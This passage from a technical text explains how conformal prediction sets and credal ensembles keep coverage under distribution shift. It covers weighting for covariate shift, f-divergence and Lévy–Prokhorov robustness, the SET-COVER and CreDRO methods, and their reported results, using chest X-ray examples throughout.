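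The 90% is an average over patients and over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration cases, the threshold's coverage varies between calibration samples with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Coverage can also differ between groups of patients. Suppose a threshold covers 95% of X-rays from fixed scanners and 70% of those from portable ones. If 20% of the calibration images come from portable scanners, the overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

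At a hospital where 60% of the images are portable, the same threshold covers only 80%. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) produced such failures on nine regression datasets. They calibrated intervals for 95% coverage, then reweighted the test cases along the direction in which the inputs vary most. Even small shifts often reduced coverage to below 95%, sometimes far below.

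### Weighting for a known covariate shift

If only the input distribution changes, weighting the calibration cases can restore coverage. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives each case a weight proportional to w(x), the ratio of the new input distribution to the old one at x. In the scanner example, w(x) is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for portable images and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for fixed ones. The threshold is the weighted 90% quantile of the scores. It might cover 97.5% of the fixed images and 85% of the portable ones, which again gives 90% at the new hospital.

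The new patient also gets a weight, w(x), placed at an infinitely high score because this patient's true label could fit worse than any seen before. If w(x) is more than a fraction α of the total weight, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label. With a total calibration weight of 100 and a coverage target of 90%, this happens when w(x) is above about 11. Patients of a kind rare in calibration therefore get uninformative sets.

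Unequal weights also make the threshold less precise. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the effective number of calibration cases with the rule of thumb (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i². For the 800 fixed and 200 portable images, this gives 1,000²/2,000 = 500, half the actual number.

They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five features. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear model on a quarter of the data and calibrated it on another quarter, aiming for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the test cases without a shift and 82.2% after they changed the distribution of two features. Weighting with the true ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%. When they estimated the ratio by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, coverage was 91.0% with either logistic regression or random forests. The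 test suits the method, since there are few features and the artificial shift has exactly the form that logistic regression assumes.

X-rays are much harder. Zech and colleagues' network recognised the hospital system from almost every image, so a classifier might give images from the new hospital a 0.999 probability of being new and calibration images a 0.001 probability. The estimated ratios would then be 999 and 0.001, so a single new image would outweigh a thousand calibration images combined, and its prediction set would have to contain every label. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) also notes that the method depends on a pure covariate shift and an accurate ratio. Unlabelled images from the new hospital help to estimate the ratio but cannot show whether P(y | x) has stayed the same.

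*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version for label shift and another with fixed weights, which it attributes to Barber and colleagues. In the second, the developer doesn't estimate a ratio but decides in advance which calibration cases, such as the most recent, are likely to resemble the new ones.

### Protection against a shift of limited size

A developer who doesn't know how the data will shift can ask for coverage under every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. Cauchois and colleagues do this for f-divergences, the distances that DRO uses to reweight training cases. Their method keeps the trained model and changes only the threshold.

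For a fixed threshold, the share of missed cases, *e*, behaves like the error rate in Hu and colleagues' result. Over a chi-squared set of radius *r*, it can therefore rise to

e + √( r e(1 − e) ).

With *r* = 0.25, keeping worst-case miscoverage at 10% requires *e* = 2.4%, so the developer calibrates at 97.6% instead of 90%. Covering a pure change in prevalence from NIH to Mount Sinai requires a radius of 9.2, which raises the calibration level to 99.9%. Certifying that level requires at least about 940 calibration cases. With fewer, the set must contain every label. If the actual shift is larger than the chosen radius, coverage falls gradually. For example, a threshold set for *r* = 0.25 still covers at least 82% of cases when the true divergence is 1.

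Total variation gives a simpler rule. A shift of at most ρ can lower the probability of any event by at most ρ, so the developer calibrates at the level 1 − α + ρ. Without the correction for a finite calibration sample, the threshold for 90% coverage under a shift of at most 0.05 is the 95% quantile of the calibration scores. An allowance of 0.08 raises the level to 98%, and 0.10 raises it to 100%. At 100%, the developer must include every label unless they know a limit on the scores of true labels, because a finite sample is not enough to establish one. Above 0.10, even a threshold that never misses under the old distribution is not enough, because more than 10% of the new cases may be of a kind that never occurred before. KL and chi-squared sets exclude such cases, so their levels stay below 100%.

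Only the distance between the distributions of scores matters, and it is never larger than the distance between the distributions of cases. Two hospitals whose images are easy to tell apart can still have similar scores, for instance if the images differ only by a metal marker that the model ignores. But computing a score requires the true label, so the developer needs labelled cases from the new hospital to measure this distance.

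When such cases are unavailable, Cauchois and colleagues propose choosing the radius from variation within the calibration data. Their program picks random directions in the input space and, along each one, looks for the region with the lowest coverage among those containing at least a share δ of the cases. It then chooses a radius large enough to reach the target coverage in these regions for most directions. A faster version uses only one direction, found by regressing the scores on the inputs. Cauchois and colleagues call their approach to estimating shifts heuristic. It protects against shifts in which future data resemble the harder parts of the present data, but data from a new scanner may not resemble them.

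### Treating inputs and labels separately

A single radius for the joint distribution must cover changes in the inputs, even though the developer could measure these from unlabelled data. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, therefore combine the two repairs. They weight the calibration scores by the estimated ratio w(x), then raise the level to allow for a change in P(y | x) with an f-divergence of at most ρ at every input. Their method reduces to that of Tibshirani and colleagues when P(y | x) does not change, and to that of Cauchois and colleagues when only P(y | x) changes.

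In Ai and Ren's simulations, the inputs had 50 features, two of which shifted, and the true KL divergence of P(y | x) was 0.01. Both ordinary and weighted conformal prediction fell short of the 90% coverage target. The joint method exceeded the target and often produced infinitely long intervals. The combined method came close to 90% when ρ was 0.01, and its intervals stayed informative.

A calculation from Ai and Ren's settings suggests that the intervals were infinite because there were too few calibration cases. Under the largest shift, the inputs alone have a KL divergence of 0.64, so the joint method needs a radius of 0.65. Keeping 90% coverage over all distributions within that radius means calibrating at the 99.994% level, which takes about 17,000 calibration cases, and Ai and Ren had 1,000. For a radius of 0.01, the level is only 93.7%.

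The separate treatment still requires a good estimate of w(x), since coverage can fall in proportion to the estimate's average error. Ai and Ren's second version also models how the scores depend on the inputs. Apart from sampling error, its loss of coverage depends on the product of the two estimation errors, so it is small if either estimate is good. The analyst must still choose ρ, and Ai and Ren suggest estimating it from a few labelled cases in the new domain or showing the user the sets for several values. For total variation, they give α ≥ ρ/2 as the condition under which 90% coverage (α = 0.1) is possible, but their definition of the distance leads to α ≥ ρ, which matches the limit of 0.10 above.

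### When the scores move

Reweighting does not handle the earlier example of monitors that read 0.05 units higher for every patient. Suppose the score is |2x − y|, the error of the linear model from the Wasserstein example. The new monitors change each score by at most 0.1, so adding 0.1 to the threshold preserves coverage.

Lévy–Prokhorov sets combine this idea with total variation. They allow every score to move by up to ε and a share ρ of the scores to move arbitrarily far. The safe threshold is the quantile at level 1 − α + ρ, plus ε. For ε = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and a target coverage of 90%, this is the 95% quantile plus 0.1.

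A Wasserstein set limits only the average movement. If the scores move by at most 0.005 on average, at most 5% of them can move by more than 0.1, so the same threshold is safe. But for the new monitors, the average movement may be as high as 0.1, and a Wasserstein set of that radius contains distributions in which 5% of the scores move by 2. By this argument, the threshold must be 2 above the 95% quantile, although 0.1 above it would have been enough. A developer who knows that a shift affects every patient slightly should therefore limit how far each score can move, not just the average.

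### A target for every domain

All these guarantees concern coverage averaged over the cases in one distribution. At NIH, where 1.2% of X-rays are positive, a model that never names pneumonia has a coverage of 98.8%. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, avoid this by requiring enough recall for every label. The recall of a label is the share of cases with that label whose set includes it. For a set-valued model *h* and a domain *e*, they define the loss

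L(h, e) = max over labels y of P_e( y is not in h(x), given that y is the true label ).

A model succeeds in a domain if this loss is below γ. With γ = 0.1, every label needs a recall above 90%. The aim is to minimise the share of domains where the model fails while keeping the sets small. Like quantile risk minimisation, this approach assumes that domains are random draws from a population.

Success in the training domains may mean nothing for the next one. Tsibulsky and colleagues prove that, with two or more features, there are arbitrarily large collections of domains in which linear models can succeed on any chosen subset and fail on the rest. No number of training domains then guarantees that success carries over to new ones for every population of domains. Their positive result assumes that the features of each class have a normal distribution in every domain, and that a class's covariance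 differs between domains only by a scale factor. For *K* labels and *d* features, a linear model that succeeds in all training domains then fails in at most a share ε of new ones, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training domains is of order

K² (d + log(K/δ)) / ε².

With two labels, ten features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 5,500, multiplied by an unspecified constant. For models that never fail in training, standard theory would replace ε² with ε, up to a logarithmic factor, but even several hundred hospitals are more than most developers have. The theorem also assumes that the recall in each training domain is known exactly, though an appendix covers finite samples.

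The training method, SET-COVER, uses a neural network with one output per label, and names every label whose output is at least 0. Training proceeds as follows:

1. For each case, the program penalises the outputs of wrong labels if they are above −1, which keeps the sets small.
2. It penalises the output of the true label if it is below 1, and multiplies this penalty by a weight for that label and domain.
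3. After every few batches, it raises the weight if the label's recall in the domain is below 90%, and lowers it otherwise.

The weights work like those of group DRO, except that a domain stops gaining weight once it reaches the target.

Tsibulsky and colleagues tested the method on image datasets from WILDS, using domains the model had not seen. The domains were patients in Camelyon (tumours in tissue samples), pairs of region and year in FMoW (land use in satellite images), and cameras in iWildCam (wild animals). For FMoW and iWildCam, they used only the three most common classes. The table gives the share of test domains with at least 90% recall for every label, and the average number of labels per set in the median domain.

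| Method | Camelyon | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, always one label | 63%, 1.00 | 8%, 1.00 | 71%, 1.00 |
| Conformal, average over domains | 33%, 1.24 | 23%, 1.10 | 73%, 1.14 |
| Conformal, separate threshold for each domain | 93%, 1.79 | 43%, 1.17 | 86%, 2.00 |
| SET-COVER | 71%, 1.05 | 72%, 1.10 | 82%, 1.01 |

The second method aims for 90% recall on average across domains, but fewer than a quarter of the FMoW domains reached that target. The third calibrates a threshold in each training domain and includes a label in its set if the label passes any of these thresholds. It reached the target most often on Camelyon and iWildCam, but Camelyon has only two labels, so an average set size of 1.79 means its sets included both for most images.

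SET-COVER produced much smaller sets on those two datasets. Its clearest success was on FMoW, where it also reached the target far more often than the other methods. On Camelyon, it reached the target in 71 ± 14% of test domains and ERM did in 63 ± 11%, a difference within the reported variation. SET-COVER missed the target in 18 to 29% of test domains, even though it was trained to meet the target in every training domain.

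### Credal predictors

A credal predictor gives a set of probability distributions over the labels for each input. Suppose three networks give the following probabilities for one X-ray:

| Network | Pneumonia | Oedema | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The lowest and highest values give the intervals 0.2–0.6, 0.3–0.7 and 0.1–0.2. The credal set can be defined as all mixtures of the three predictions, or as every distribution within the intervals. The second set is larger. For example, it includes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which is not a mixture of the three predictions.

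If a user keeps every label that is most probable under at least one distribution in the credal set, the prediction is "pneumonia or oedema". Unlike a conformal set, this set of labels has no coverage guarantee, because all three networks may be wrong. The conformal credal sets of Javanmardi and colleagues do guarantee coverage of the true label distribution, but only when the cases are exchangeable.

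Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that most credal predictors combine networks that differ only in their random starting values, so the width of the set mainly reflects chance in training. Their method, CreDRO, also varies how robust the networks are. Each network trains on the highest-loss fraction δ of every batch, which approximates CVaR. With five networks, δ is 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, and the last network is an ordinary ERM model. The credal set contains all distributions within the resulting probability intervals.

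Wang and colleagues measure a prediction's uncertainty by subtracting the lowest entropy in the set from the highest. Entropy is 0 for a certain prediction and highest when all labels are equally probable. In the X-ray example, entropy ranges from 0.80 to 1.05, so the uncertainty is 0.25. If all networks gave the same probabilities, the uncertainty would be 0, even if each network split the probability equally between two labels.

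The main test was detecting unfamiliar images. Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then mixed its test images with images from other datasets. The score is the AUC in per cent, here the probability that an unfamiliar image gets higher uncertainty than a familiar one.

| Method | Places365 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 90.0 | 90.6 |
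| Credal Bayesian networks | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Credal ensembling | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| Credal wrapper | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Credal deep ensembles | 91.8 | 91.2 |
| Credal sets from relative likelihood | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| CreDRO | 92.7 | 92.5 |

CreDRO leads the best other credal method by about one point. Compared with the ordinary ensemble, it raised the score from 94.8 to 97.4 for house numbers (SVHN), from 92.9 to 96.4 for pictures of clothing (FMNIST) and from 88.9 to 91.1 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, robust training without credal sets and credal sets from an ordinary ensemble (the credal wrapper) both scored 91.6, so robust training and credal sets each add about a point. The average of CreDRO's predictions was also slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 itself, at 96.4% compared with 95.7%.

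It is less clear that the gain comes from simulating different shifts. In an ensemble of five networks, Wang and colleagues raised the lowest fraction of each batch used for training from 0.5 to 0.9, and the scores changed by half a point or less. They attribute this small change to the mix of fractions in the ensemble, but if that mix mattered most, narrowing its range should have weakened the method.

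Training on high-loss cases could also make the networks learn from wrong labels, as in the COMPAS experiments with CVaR. When Wang and colleagues changed 20% of the training labels, the score of a five-network ensemble on CIFAR-100 fell from 91.4 to 83.6. It still scored higher than a version that selected cases at random (78.9) and the best other credal method (82.6).

### Detecting a shift is not the same as handling it

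A high detection score means that unfamiliar images tend to get wide sets, but it does not limit the error rate on unfamiliar images, whether their sets are wide or narrow. Set width also cannot reveal a shift that changes only the correct labels, such as the one from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3, because a credal predictor gives the same set for the same measurements.

Selective classification is a more relevant test, because it measures accuracy after the model has rejected its most uncertain cases. Wang and colleagues trained on tissue images from three Camelyon17 hospitals that used one make of scanner, and tested on two hospitals with other makes. CreDRO had the best overall trade-off between accuracy and rejections. Credal deep ensembles became less accurate as they rejected more images, so their uncertainty was misleading under this shift. They had nevertheless detected unfamiliar photographs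 about as well as the other credal methods.

This is good evidence that CreDRO's uncertainty is useful at those two hospitals. A third hospital would still need labelled cases of its own, or an assumption about how far it differs from the others, to work out how many images to reject for an error rate of, say, 5%.

### Coverage compared with risk

A prediction set that misses the true label has a loss of 1, so the miss rate is a risk, and bounds on risk over a set of distributions also apply to it. In the earlier example of two radiologists who disagree on 20% of X-rays, a model that gives single labels has a worst-case error rate of at least 10%, but a model that can recognise the disputed images and gives both labels for them always covers both radiologists' answers, with an average of 1.2 labels per image. The disagreement then leads to larger sets instead of errors, and someone still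 has to decide what to do with the disputed patients.

Average coverage can be high while coverage in one domain is poor, and average risk can mislead in the same way. Suppose ten hospitals have equally many patients, and coverage is 95% at nine of them and 45% at the tenth. The average is 90%, so a 90% guarantee for the pooled patients holds even though the tenth hospital's sets miss more than half of the true labels. A developer who knows the hospitals can calibrate each one separately and use the highest of the resulting thresholds, which protects every mixture of them, as group DRO does for risk. The share of domains that reach a target doesn't limit how badly the model does in the others, and neither does a quantile of the domain risks.

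Set size directly measures how conservative the predictions are, and it can be calculated without true labels. Measuring how much performance a DRO model sacrifices at a new hospital requires labelled cases and another model for comparison. If a hospital raises its calibration level from 90% to 95% and the average set grows from 1.2 to 1.9 labels, the extra protection adds 0.7 labels per patient. Coverage is harder to check, because small sets at a new hospital can mean either that its patients are easy to diagnose or that the model is confidently wrong.
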